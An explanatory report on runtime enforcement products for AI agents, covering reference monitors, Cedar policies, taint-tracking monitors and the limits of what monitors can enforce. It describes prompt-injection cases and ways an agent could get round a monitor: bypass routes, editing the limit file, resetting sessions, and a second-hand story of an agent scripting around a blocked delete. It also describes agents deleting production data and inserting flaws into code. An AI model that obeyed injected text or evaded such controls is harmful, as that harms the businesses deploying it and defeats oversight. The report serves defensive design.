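# Runtime policy enforcement for AI agents as a business for independent vendors

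## What is runtime enforcement for AI agents, and who sells it?

Runtime enforcement for AI agents checks each action an agent proposes against an organisation's rules before the action takes effect, and can block it. An AI agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, with limited human direction at each step. Agents answer customers, change records and move money, so the companies that deploy them want some assurance that a mistaken or manipulated agent cannot do much damage. Amazon, Microsoft and other companies that host agents now include such checks in their products, and security companies and startups sell their own. Whether these outside sellers have a lasting business depends largely on what they sell, and enforcement itself is narrower than most of the products that vendors market alongside it.

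### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a $500 camera arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's support agent consists of a model and a harness, an ordinary program that acts on the model's output and returns the results. The harness sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request to run an outside function. Here the call names a refund tool and gives an amount, 500. The harness runs the function, the payment system sends the money, and the harness passes the result back to the model, which writes the customer a reply. A real case would probably repeat this loop several times before any refund, to look up the order and read the returns policy.

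The model's role is to produce text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes a contract in which the model emits a request and other code carries it out. A check can intervene between the request and its execution, while the refund is still a few lines of text that the harness can discard and before the money has left the account. The shop does not always control this step, though. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the customer's application receives anything.

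Many tool calls now use a common format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a single replacement for the custom connection that each new data source had needed. Downloads of its developer kits have passed 400 million a month, a fourfold increase within the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An MCP tool call is a short message with the tool's name and arguments in fixed places, so a vendor that built neither the agent nor the tool can write software that reads it.

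The check compares the call against a policy, a stated rule about which actions an agent may take and under what conditions. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, uses nearly the same example in its tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*. A developer places a refund tool behind a gateway, a server that carries traffic between agents and tools and can check it on the way, and writes a one-line policy that permits refunds below $1,000. A $500 request goes through. The gateway denies a $2,000 request, which never reaches the refund function. The product blocks any action that no rule permits, and a forbidding rule overrides a permitting one when both match. Permissions granted in advance might settle only whether the agent may use the refund tool at all, whereas this policy tests the amount of each refund. Because the amount is its only condition, it would permit a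 $900 refund to somebody who had never bought anything.

A model can propose a bad refund by mistake. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that agents may misinterpret business rules or act outside their intended authority. A bad refund can also result from prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as instructions. For example, a line hidden in an attached receipt might state that a manager has already approved $2,000. The security company CrowdStrike has reported malicious prompts injected into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations, a figure that Orchid Security, an identity-security vendor, repeats in its article for The Hacker News. The $1,000 rule does not have to detect the error or the injection, because it checks the refund amount, which is over the limit in either case.

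A check can allow an action, block it, or hold it until a person decides. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current MCP specification that covers tool calls, recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call. The protocol lets application developers decide what form any such approval takes.

The checks an organisation needs depend on what its agent can do. In May the research firm Gartner (2026) sorted agents into four levels of autonomy. Agents at the two lower levels have read-only access, so a runtime check only has to control what they may read. Agents at the third level act after a person approves every action, and those at the fourth act alone within set limits while people review exceptions and logs. Gartner's analyst Shiva Varma warned that time pressure and fatigue can turn approvals into "a false sense of safety". Someone who has already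 approved hundreds of requests that day is probably not reading each new one. Automated enforcement appeals to companies largely because it takes over routine approvals.

### The reference monitor

In computer security, the ideal version of such a check is called a reference monitor, which a US Air Force study under James P. Anderson described in 1972. It must approve every access to a protected resource, be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and be simple enough to analyse and test completely. *VIGIL* (2026), a research system that polices the skills agents load, applies this idea to agents. Its monitor is a trusted component that sits between the agent and any security-relevant event and aborts events that violate policy.

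The refund example shows how each requirement can fail. If the agent can also reach the payment system another way, such as through a general-purpose command line with a stored password, it can bypass the check on the refund tool. If it can edit the file that holds the $1,000 limit, it can alter the monitor. And if a large language model approves refunds, nobody can test that model completely, however well it does on average.

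*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the monitor's work as a cycle of three steps: intercept, evaluate, commit. When the agent proposes a tool call *t*, the monitor suspends it and computes the state that would follow, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where *s* is the part of the current state relevant to the policy and Δ describes what each call does. The monitor then applies the policy to *s′*. If the verdict is "block", the monitor discards *s′*, the state remains *s*, and the agent receives structured feedback so that it can try something else. Otherwise the tool runs and *s′* becomes the new state. For example, if a shop has refunded a customer $800 today under a daily limit of $1,000, a further $500 would bring the total to $1,300, so the monitor blocks the call and the total stays at $800.

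An agent that gets no response when a call is blocked may repeat the call or report a refund that never happened. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks disallowed calls and explains the denial to the caller. In one example, it blocks an email before it is sent. The monitor can also insert a password or key into an approved web request on the server's side, so the agent never holds the credential and has one fewer way to bypass the monitor.

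Commercial products meet the 1972 standard only in part, and careful vendors word their claims accordingly. AWS promises to intercept every agent action that passes through its gateway, but the promise doesn't cover anything the agent can reach by another route. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a research survey, makes the general point that where a policy is enforced determines which operations the monitor can see and which effects it can block.

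### Testing, alerts and filters

Much of what vendors sell as agent security doesn't intervene between a tool call and its effect. The Agent Security Index, a directory, listed 102 products on 20 November 2026, including 16 under red teaming and evaluation. Red teaming means attacking an agent to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. A red team might find that the shop's support agent refunds a forged receipt in one attempt out of twenty. The shop can use that result to improve the agent, but the test can't block the refund when a real customer later submits a forged receipt.

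Another 13 products in the index record what agents did, for debugging and audit. This kind of monitoring can flag a $2,000 refund, but only after the money has gone. Such an alert is much more useful when somebody can reverse the action than when nobody can, as when an agent has emailed a customer list to a stranger. Buyers can easily mistake monitoring for enforcement. Orchid Security, which has a product to sell in this area, wrote in The Hacker News that many standalone oversight platforms lean towards observation, and that visibility alone will not stop a bad action. The distinction is sound despite Orchid's commercial interest.

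Filters are harder to tell from enforcement because they also work while the agent runs and can block things. The index lists 17 filtering products that sit in front of or around a language model and stop prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe output. These filters examine language, so one that reads only an agent's messages will pass a harmless note to a customer even if the agent's tool call sends money to the wrong account. Some products now check both. Check Point's AI Guardrails, which began as the startup Lakera's filter, screens tool calls as well as prompts, and Fortinet's gateway does something similar. Because of this overlap, a buyer learns less from a product's label than from asking whether it can stop a specific tool call, based on its arguments, before the tool runs.

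The index has no separate category for enforcement. Some of it falls under the 17 MCP gateways and scanners, and some under the 23 platforms for "agent runtime security & posture", each of which finds a company's agents, monitors them and enforces policy.

### How the market got its name

Analysts have settled on the term "guardian agents". Gartner (2024) predicted in October that by 2028, 40% of chief information officers would demand guardian agents to "track, oversee, or contain" the results of AI agents' actions. The term thus covered both tracking and enforcement (containing) from the start. Gartner (2025) separated three types the following June. Reviewers check what an AI system has written, and monitors track actions so that a person or another system can follow up. Only the third type, protectors, does what enforcement vendors promise, which is to adjust or block actions while the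 agent is operating.

The name "guardian agent" is slightly misleading because the technology doesn't always involve one AI supervising another. Gartner described guardian agents in 2025 as AI-based technologies, but the same announcement also mentions deterministic evaluations, and AWS's one-line refund rule uses no AI when it runs. By early 2026 the description had broadened to a mix of AI governance and runtime controls, according to IT Brew's *guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026), which includes an interview with the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan.

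Gartner published its first *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* on 25 February 2026. Orchid Security's article quotes from it at some length. The guide defines guardian agents as technology that supervises AI agents and helps keep their actions within goals and boundaries, and it makes three areas mandatory:

- visibility and traceability, so that an organisation can see and follow what each agent does;
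- continuous assurance and evaluation, so that it can stay confident that agents remain secure and compliant;
- runtime inspection and enforcement, which keeps agents' actions and outputs in line with "defined intentions, goals, and governance policies".

So runtime enforcement is one required part of a larger bundle. A startup with an excellent enforcement engine but no inventory of the customer's agents would not meet the definition, which gives vendors a reason to build or buy the missing pieces. Because the definition mentions outputs, it also covers filtering them, in addition to controlling actions.

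A Gartner Market Guide lists representative vendors without rating them, so a vendor's announcement that Gartner has "recognised" it in this one means less than it seems to. The market was also small when the guide appeared. Gartner found mainly prototypes and pilots and, according to IT Brew, estimated that companies spend under 1% of their AI agent budgets on guardian agents, rising to between 5% and 7% by 2028. Larger published figures measure other markets, such as the almost $4.8 billion that Gartner (2026) forecast in August for "securing AI" in 2027, which covers far more than the supervision of agents. Gartner does rate sellers in a neighbouring category, "AI Agent Management Platforms", and Microsoft announced that it was named a Leader in the 2026 Magic Quadrant for that category (Abdo and Smith, 2026).

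### Three kinds of seller

Agent and cloud platforms supply the model, the computing or the tools for building agents, and offer enforcement along with them. Besides AWS, the example above, they include Microsoft, Google Cloud and Salesforce, whose customers build agents inside its sales and support software.

Established security companies, such as Check Point, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, sold firewalls or protection for laptops and networks before AI agents were in use. Several of them entered this market by buying other companies. SentinelOne owns Prompt Security, and F5 owns the former CalypsoAI. Litan told IT Brew that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Check Point were all buying AI security vendors that were moving into guardian agents. Of the 102 products in the Agent Security Index, 28 are labeled "acquired or parent-owned".

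The rest are startups whose whole business is agent security. One is Lasso Security, which announced a $30 million funding round in September 2026.

In this report, an independent vendor sells enforcement but not the models, cloud or agent platform that it polices. A vendor can be independent whatever its size or age, and even if a larger company owns it. Astrix was a startup in February, when Mogilevsky (2026), in *Astrix Named in the Gartner® Market Guide for Guardian Agents*, announced its listing among the vendors that manage agents' identities. Cisco bought it later in the year, as an industry analyst recounted to Zorz (2026), in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*. For a customer that runs its agents on AWS, Astrix is still independent, because Cisco does not supply those agents and has no AWS revenue to protect when its product blocks something.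 If Amazon had bought Astrix instead, that customer would have lost an independent vendor. Gartner's case for a neutral layer of supervision depends on this kind of independence, which a large security company can have as well as a startup can.

Some vendors are hard to classify because they also sell products for building agents. A third-party summary of the guide, *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, groups IBM and ServiceNow with CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, but IBM and ServiceNow both sell such products. ServiceNow is independent when it supervises an agent that runs on Google's cloud, but it is the platform vendor when it supervises one of its own agents.

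## How does it differ from static access control?

In static access control, an administrator assigns permissions to an identity or role in advance, and they stay the same whatever the agent has done in its current task. Runtime enforcement can take the agent's earlier actions into account, but not every product does, and the two approaches overlap more than their names suggest. Any company that might buy runtime enforcement already has access control in its cloud account, databases and payment system, where an administrator can decide what an agent may access before it runs. A separate enforcement product has to stop something that these permissions would allow.

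### Lists, roles and attributes

*Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a handbook for US federal agencies from NIST, the US standards institute, sets out the main kinds of access control. The simplest is the access control list, which is attached to a resource, such as a file or a refund tool, and names the identities that may use it and what each may do. When an agent presents its credential, the system looks for a matching entry. The owner has already decided to grant access by putting the agent on the list, and that decision stands until somebody takes the agent off. NIST warns that identities accumulate privileges when nobody takes them off these lists.

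Roles save some of that work. An administrator defines a role such as "customer support", gives it a set of permissions, and assigns agents to it. A company with 50 support agents can then change what all of them may do by editing one role. But when a request arrives, the system has little more information than it had with a list: the agent's role, the tool, and the operations the role permits. Roles are poorly suited to decisions that depend on several facts at once, such as where a person is and whether they have had recent training. An administrator can create a separate role for every combination, but this leads to what NIST calls "role explosion".

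Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces fixed assignments with rules that can refer to attributes of the requester, attributes of the object, and conditions such as the time of day or the current threat level. In the NIST guide's example, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department can view the records of heart patients. If one of them moves to another department, her department attribute changes and her next request for those records fails, without anyone editing the rule or the records. NIST treats access control lists and role-based access control as special cases of ABAC in which the only attribute is an identity or a role.

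Attribute-based systems therefore already evaluate their rules when a request arrives, so they differ from runtime enforcement in degree. The $1,000 refund rule in AWS's tutorial is stateless, meaning that the system can apply it using only the current request. An ordinary attribute-based system could enforce it with a slight adaptation. In the guide, requesters and objects have attributes but operations do not, so a strict designer would treat the refund request as the object and the amount as one of its attributes.

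An access control system can even enforce history-aware rules, whose verdicts depend on earlier actions or on where the data came from. NIST says that only the rule language and "the richness of the available attributes" limit what such a system can enforce. One of those attributes could be the amount an agent has refunded so far today, but some program has to recalculate that total after every refund and supply it before the next decision. Much of what a vendor sells with a history-aware rule is this upkeep.

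### Forty refunds

Suppose a shop's support agent has a role that permits refunds, and a rule caps each refund at $200. The agent, mistaken or manipulated, issues 40 refunds of $199. The role and the cap allow each one, so the shop loses $7,960. A lower cap would not help much, because with a $100 limit the agent could still issue 80 refunds of $99, for a total of $7,920.

With an added limit of $500 per session, where a session is one run of the agent on one task, the monitor keeps a running total of refunds. The first two refunds, of $199 each, bring the total to $398. The third would bring it to $597, so the monitor blocks it and the other 37, and the shop loses $398. A refund of $102 or less would still go through.

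The limit also blocks some valid claims, such as $597 for three broken items at $199 each, so the shop would probably want the monitor to hold the third refund for a person to review. A per-session limit also fails if the agent, or somebody manipulating it, can start new sessions freely, because 20 sessions with two refunds each come to the same $7,960. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) avoids this by capping the total transferred to each recipient per day, using a clock that the agent cannot set. An attacker with 40 customer accounts could get round that cap, and only a limit across all recipients would catch the pattern. The monitor also has to record each approved refund before it considers the next. Otherwise, if the agent sends two calls at once and the monitor checks both against a total of $199, both pass.

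Many products that check actions at runtime have no such memory. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences that ship with agents mostly test one call or one prompt at a time. Developers can often add a history check with custom code, but they have to rewrite it for each application, and the result is hard to audit. A buyer who already has attribute-based access control could test a vendor's product with the 40 refunds. If the product allows all 40, its rules are of the same kind as the buyer's existing ones, though it may still be easier to install or manage.

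### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Memory widens the range of rules a monitor can enforce, but some rules remain out of reach for any monitor, however well a vendor builds it. The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out where that boundary lies. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered every mechanism that watches a program's steps and halts the program when the next step would break a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls both belong to this class. Such a mechanism has only the steps so far to go on. It has no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done instead. Write σ for one run of the program, as a sequence of steps, and σ[..*i*] for its first *i* steps. An enforceable policy then has to meet three conditions:

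1. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Once the steps so far break the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor can't wait to find out.
3. Every run that breaks the policy breaks it at some finite point. If σ violates the policy, there is some *i* for which σ[..*i*] already violates it.

Computer scientists call a policy that meets these conditions a safety property, which means it requires that some bad thing never happens. The $500 limit is one, because the violation would show at the third refund. Basin (2012) confirms that access rules based on history belong to this class in general. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this policy has two states, so it needs only one bit of memory. It starts in "no file read", moves to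 "file read" when the program reads one, and from then on rejects any attempt to send.

Under these conditions, a monitor can't guarantee that something good will eventually happen. In Schneider's online commerce example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, the shop can't use a monitor to guarantee that every valid claim eventually gets a refund, because an unpaid claim could always be paid later. A monitor also can't enforce a five-day deadline for refunds. The deadline gives a definite moment when a refund becomes late, but the monitor can only halt the agent, which doesn't stop the deadline from passing and delays the refund further.

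A monitor also cannot enforce rules about what may influence a decision, and these may matter more to a company that answers to regulators. Suppose the shop requires that a customer's nationality never affect the outcome of a claim. Checking this would require comparing the run with another in which the same customer had a different nationality, but the monitor has access to only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as never letting the support agent read the nationality field. This achieves the goal, but it also forbids runs in which the agent would have read the field and ignored it. Schneider notes that all monitors meant to prevent information flow over-restrict in this way.

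A monitor cannot enforce even a safety property if the program can bypass the monitor, and Schneider warned that some ways of sending a message may lie "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. But in his theory, when two monitors check the same program, they enforce both policies, so a company can add an outside vendor's rules to those of its cloud provider without weakening either set.

AI agents fit this theory imperfectly. Ray imagines an assistant that handles email and payments under three rules: a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access, and a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved addresses. Ordinary code can check the first two rules exactly. The third depends on whether an email contains personal information, which a classifier will sometimes get wrong.

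Payments are also hard to take back. Some monitors can hold an action and release it later, which lets them enforce rules that Schneider's monitors can't. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, then releasing both. A check that must allow or block the payment immediately either risks allowing a payment that is never confirmed or stops agents that would have confirmed.

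### Acting on somebody else's authority

All of these controls can also fail when a request is made under a valid identity but on behalf of the wrong person. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, which involved a compiler (a program that translates other programs) on a shared computer at the company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

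The permission check worked as designed. The compiler held authority from both the operators and the user, and it could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy said that access lists do not solve this problem, but left the demonstration as an exercise for the reader. His solution was the capability, a single token that identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having the right to use that file.

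An agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy of much the same kind. It uses the shop's authority to make refunds while following an instruction hidden in a stranger's receipt. Capabilities would help here too. A token that can refund only the order under discussion would prevent the hidden text from redirecting the money to a different order. The text could still cause the agent to refund this order without good reason, because the token permits that refund.

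The problem can also arise without an attacker. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which office staff use to build agents, the maker of an agent can connect its tools with their own login. The agent then uses the maker's credentials for every user, as Microsoft's documentation explains, and may share more than it should. For example, if a payroll manager builds an agent to answer questions about holidays and connects it to the payroll system, a trainee could ask it what a colleague earns. The request would reach the payroll system under the manager's login, so the system would return the salary. *Runtime Security for AI Agents*, a market report by the analysts He, Place and Ram, calls this the maker identity problem.

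A monitor that receives only the manager's identity would let the request through as well. If the agent instead runs under the login of whoever is using it, the payroll system's ordinary permissions block the request. Microsoft scheduled 25 August 2026 for the general release of a control, off by default, that lets administrators require this, according to a notice reproduced by the IT firm Itelio. Companies can also use settings to correct several of the ten common mistakes that Microsoft (2026) reports finding in customers' agents, including sharing an agent too broadly and giving it excessive privileges. A vendor who cites these mistakes as the reason to buy history-aware enforcement is overselling it.

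### A deleted database

Agents also do harm with no attacker and no mistaken identity. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells a product called Agent Guardian and so has a commercial interest in finding such cases. In one of the best-documented cases, an agent deleted the online platform behind Alexey Grigorev's programming courses on the evening of 26 February 2026. Grigorev, who was responsible, gives an hour-by-hour account in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

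He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a new website to AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a "state file". He had ignored the agent's advice and put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the live course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also switched to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the existing resources and started to build everything again.

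He noticed and stopped it. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls telling the agent to leave production alone, delete only the new resources, and show him the list first. While the agent cleaned up, he copied the old state file across. The agent unpacked it into the working folder, so Terraform's records now described the live platform. The agent then suggested running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file, as a simpler way to finish. He thought this made sense and let it run. The command removed the network, the servers, and a database with two and a half years of students' work, including one table of 1,943,200 rows. It also removed the database's automatic backups. AWS had kept a copy that he couldn't see, and restored it about 24 hours later.

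Fortune (2026) traced the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, and the AI Incident Database lists it as incident 1424. The agent had permission for every step, because Grigorev had given it access to the account and turned off the approval prompts.

Deletion protection would have saved the data. This static database setting makes AWS refuse any request to delete the database until somebody turns the setting off, and Grigorev switched it on afterwards. A history-aware rule could also have worked, and he had already stated one when he told the agent to delete only the new resources. A monitor with a record of what the agent had created that evening would have blocked the deletion of an older database. But it would have needed to check the individual delete requests on their way to AWS, because the command "terraform destroy" doesn't list what it will delete. Asking for approval would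 probably have changed nothing, since Grigorev saw the command before it ran and agreed with it. He now reads a full list of planned changes and runs the commands himself.

### Are tight permissions enough?

Grigorev concluded that an agent should have no access to a production database, and many security engineers would agree. He mentions a post about someone who had blocked a deletion command, after which OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a short Python script that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but it shows why he trusts limits on access more than filters on commands. An agent with enough permissions can also switch off his own deletion protection. If a company gives each agent only the access it needs, through credentials that expire within minutes, it is fair to ask what a runtime monitor would add.

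In some cases static access control is enough. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's production data during development work. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of development and production databases. An agent doesn't need live data to write and test code, so the separation doesn't limit its work. A separate AWS account for the new website would have protected Grigorev's courses in the same way, though he considers that too much overhead for someone working alone.

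The refund agent is different because refunds are its job. If it issues one every ten seconds, 40 refunds take less than seven minutes, so a credential that expires after fifteen minutes would cover them all. The shop could instead issue a fresh credential for each refund, but the software issuing the credentials would then need the running total to decide whether to issue the third one. That software would be doing the history check.

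A better version of the objection is that the limit belongs in the payment system, which already records every refund and which the agent can't bypass. This is probably the best place for a simple spending limit, and a shop whose payment system supports one doesn't need to buy it from a security vendor.

Rules that span several systems are harder to enforce with static access control. Suppose the shop forbids its agent to email outsiders after it has read the full customer list. The database records the read and the mail server handles the email, but neither system has a record of both. The shop could remove one of the two permissions or divide the work between two agents, but a support agent often has to look up a customer's details and then write to that customer. A monitor that covers both systems can connect the two events. The rule is still crude, since it would block a legitimate reply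 even if the agent had opened the list for a good reason. A finer rule would track where the data in the email came from.

He and colleagues argue that permissions fall short because an agent can stay within them and still do something harmful or unintended. They want products to judge the agent's intent at each step, for example by distinguishing a request for one customer's record from an export of all of them. They concede that such judgements sometimes block legitimate work and sometimes miss real harm while giving a false sense of security, so some vendors deliberately keep to fixed, predictable rules. The $500 limit fits poorly into their division between fixed access rules and judgements of intent. It depends on what the agent has already done, but it always gives the same result for the same history, so a company can enforce it without software that guesses the agent's intent.

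## How does an enforcement layer decide whether to allow an action?

An enforcement layer gathers facts about a proposed tool call and applies the company's policy to them. Products differ mainly in which facts they use and how they decide. Some apply rules that consider only the current call (stateless) or also earlier ones (history-aware). Others use a language model or classifier (a model-based judge) to estimate whether the action is acceptable, and some combine all of these.

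### One decision, step by step

Take the shop's support agent as it proposes its third $199 refund under the $500 session limit. FORGE, the research monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, would handle the call roughly as follows:

1. It intercepts the call before the refund tool receives it.
2. It gathers facts about the action (a refund of $199), the identity behind it (this agent, working for this customer) and the history (two refunds, $398 in total).
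3. It evaluates the policy and finds that the refund would exceed the limit.
4. It returns a verdict, in this case a denial.
5. It tells the agent why.
6. It records the decision.

A wrong fact at step 2 produces a wrong verdict, however good the policy is. The agent's software supplies a certificate, token or key to show whose request it is. FORGE verifies this credential inside the policy engine, so a compromised agent can't substitute another user's name. The history can also lag behind events, so FORGE delays its verdict until its record includes everything that led up to the call.

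The record from step 6 lets an auditor reconstruct the decision and supplies the history for the next one. It has to distinguish completed refunds from those the monitor denied, or the shop would count money that was never refunded.

When no rule applies, FORGE falls back on a default that the company has chosen. The policy has to list everything dangerous if the default is to allow, or everything the agent needs if the default is to deny.

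### Rules about a single request

Cedar, the open-source policy language used for AWS's $1,000 refund rule, is the basis of the enforcement product that AWS announced in March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). *AutoCedar* (2026), a research system that writes Cedar policies, describes each request as having a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context, which holds other information such as the arguments of the tool call. A rule starts with "permit" or "forbid" and states which principals, actions and resources it covers. It can add a "when" condition, which must be true for the rule to apply, and an "unless" condition, which must be false.

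AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an agent that can apply bulk discounts. Simplified, the rule is:

> permit: apply bulk discount
> when: tier = Platinum and quantity ≥ 50
> unless: the products include a limited edition or a seasonal special

A Platinum customer who orders 60 ordinary mugs gets the discount. A Gold customer doesn't, nor does a Platinum customer who orders 49 mugs, or 60 with one limited edition among them. Nobody had to write a rule against these cases, because Cedar denies whatever no rule permits. For a request *r*, the whole decision is:

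allow(*r*) ⇔ (some permit rule matches *r*) and (no forbid rule matches *r*)

The order of the rules makes no difference. Adding a forbid rule can only shrink the set of allowed requests, so a security team can ban refunds on orders more than 90 days old without reading every permission that other teams have written. But a careless forbid rule can disable a permission without anyone noticing. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers and a second forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers, so Gold customers can't get any refunds.

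The discount rule takes the customer's tier from a signed token that the identity system issued and the model can't forge. It takes the quantity and product types from the tool call, which the model wrote. AWS points out that the rule still confines those arguments to permitted values. This is enough when the argument determines the effect. For example, if the call specifies $199, the payment system pays $199, so a false figure gains nothing. But when an argument only describes something, a false value can still satisfy the rule. If the model enters a quantity of 50 for an order of 30, the rule permits the discount, and only the discount tool or the order system can catch the error. AWS's 90-day rule has the same weakness, because the order date is also an argument of the call. A careful policy writer would take such facts from a system that the model can't write to.

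Cedar has no loops and keeps no state. These restrictions let AWS translate each policy into a mathematical formula and use automated reasoning to examine every possible request, rather than a sample of test cases. The analysis finds several kinds of mistake:

- A rule that can never apply. One example requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, where the author meant "or".
- A rule that always applies, such as one that permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100.
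- Rules that conflict, like the two that left Gold customers without refunds.
- A change that loosens a policy by accident. Suppose the discount rule excludes limited editions, and someone narrows the exclusion to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which it used to deny, goes through.

AWS also uses this kind of reasoning before the agent proposes an action. When an agent requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out any tool that the policy would always deny, so the model receives no information about that tool.

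None of this catches a rule that is consistent but wrong. If the author types 5 where the company meant 50, every check passes.

Because Cedar keeps no state, it also can't enforce the $500 session limit unless another program supplies the running total.

### Rules about what happened before

AWS has since built that program. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports on Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can depend on the agent's earlier actions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and the engine records each session's events so that rules can count them or add them up.

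One rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids a transfer if it would bring the session's total over the past five minutes to 3,000 or more. With transfers of 1,000 each, the first two go through and the third fails. The shop could write its refund limit the same way, but the caller supplies the session's identifier and could still reset the total by starting a new session. Another rule permits a transfer only to an account number that an earlier lookup returned, so the agent can't pay an account it made up.

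A list of past events shows that the agent looked up an account before paying it. It is harder to tell from such a list where the contents of an email came from, because the data may have passed through several documents and messages on the way. FORGE is designed for this problem. Its main example has seven events:

- *v*₀: a system message configures the agent.
- *v*₁: the user asks for a summary of an outside vendor's document.
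- *v*₂: the agent calls the tool that reads files.
- *v*₃: the document comes back, with a hidden instruction to send internal data to an outside address.
- *v*₄: the agent asks for a sensitive internal file.
- *v*₅: the file's contents come back.
- *v*₆: the agent proposes an email to somebody outside the company.

FORGE stores these events as a graph that links each event to any later event it may have influenced. It cannot observe the model's reasoning, so it treats everything the model has read as a possible influence on what the model does next.

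The policy is written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Below, ← means "holds if" and ∧ means "and".

- Tainted(*e*) ← UntrustedInput(*e*). An event is tainted if it is untrusted input.
- Tainted(*e*) ← DependsOn(*e*, *d*) ∧ Tainted(*d*). An event is also tainted if it depends on a tainted event.
- HasSecret(*e*) ← SensitiveInput(*e*). An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input.
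- HasSecret(*e*) ← DependsOn(*e*, *d*) ∧ HasSecret(*d*). Secrets spread from event to event just as taint does.
- Deny(*a*) ← ExternalSend(*a*) ∧ Tainted(*a*) ∧ HasSecret(*a*). The monitor denies any action that sends something outside, is tainted and carries a secret.

When the agent proposes the email, the monitor starts from the facts that *v*₃ is untrusted, that *v*₅ is sensitive, and that *v*₆ is an external send that depends on both. The first rule marks *v*₃ as tainted, and the second carries the taint to *v*₆. The third and fourth rules track the secret from *v*₅ to *v*₆ in the same way. The email now meets all three conditions of the last rule, so the monitor blocks it.

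The second and fourth rules apply to their own results, so labels can pass through any number of steps. If the agent had copied the secret into a note and a second agent had drafted the email from that note, both labels would still have reached the email. The monitor also never has to recognise the hidden instruction as an attack, which is difficult for language models.

This policy may allow more than a company expects. If the agent reads the secret file but nothing untrusted, the email isn't tainted and no rule denies it. A company that never wants the file to leave would need another rule.

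The policy also blocks too much. Once the agent has read both documents, it can't even send an outsider a note to confirm a meeting. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also describes a finer policy that checks where the destination address came from. It allows an address from the user's request or the company's records, but not one that appears only in the vendor's document. In tests, agents finished nearly twice as many ordinary tasks under this policy as under a stricter one based on labels.

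Someone still has to decide which sources are untrusted and which files are sensitive. If the monitor fails to record a link between two events, the labels don't pass from the first event to the second.

Coding agents add a further difficulty, because a tool call may be a shell command whose text doesn't reveal what it will do. In an example from the paper on Google's research monitor *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and deny the second.

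Tether attaches labels to files and uses them to decide what an agent may do. If an agent copies an inventory labelled "sensitive" into a report, the report gets the same label, and the agent can't upload it because the policy allows uploads only of public files. To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable copy of the file system, watches which files it reads and writes, and holds its network requests until it has checked that the policy allows them. The method errs towards caution, because a search through every file on the computer also opens the secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and may block its later work.

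### Judging intent

Some harmful actions break no rule about tools, amounts or data flows. An agent with permission to edit a program can insert a flaw into it, and the edit looks like any other until somebody reads the code. Sistla and colleagues put 28.2% of the runs they examined from one benchmark, and 22.1% from another, in this group. No monitor based on fixed rules can handle these cases, which makes them the best argument for a model-based judge.

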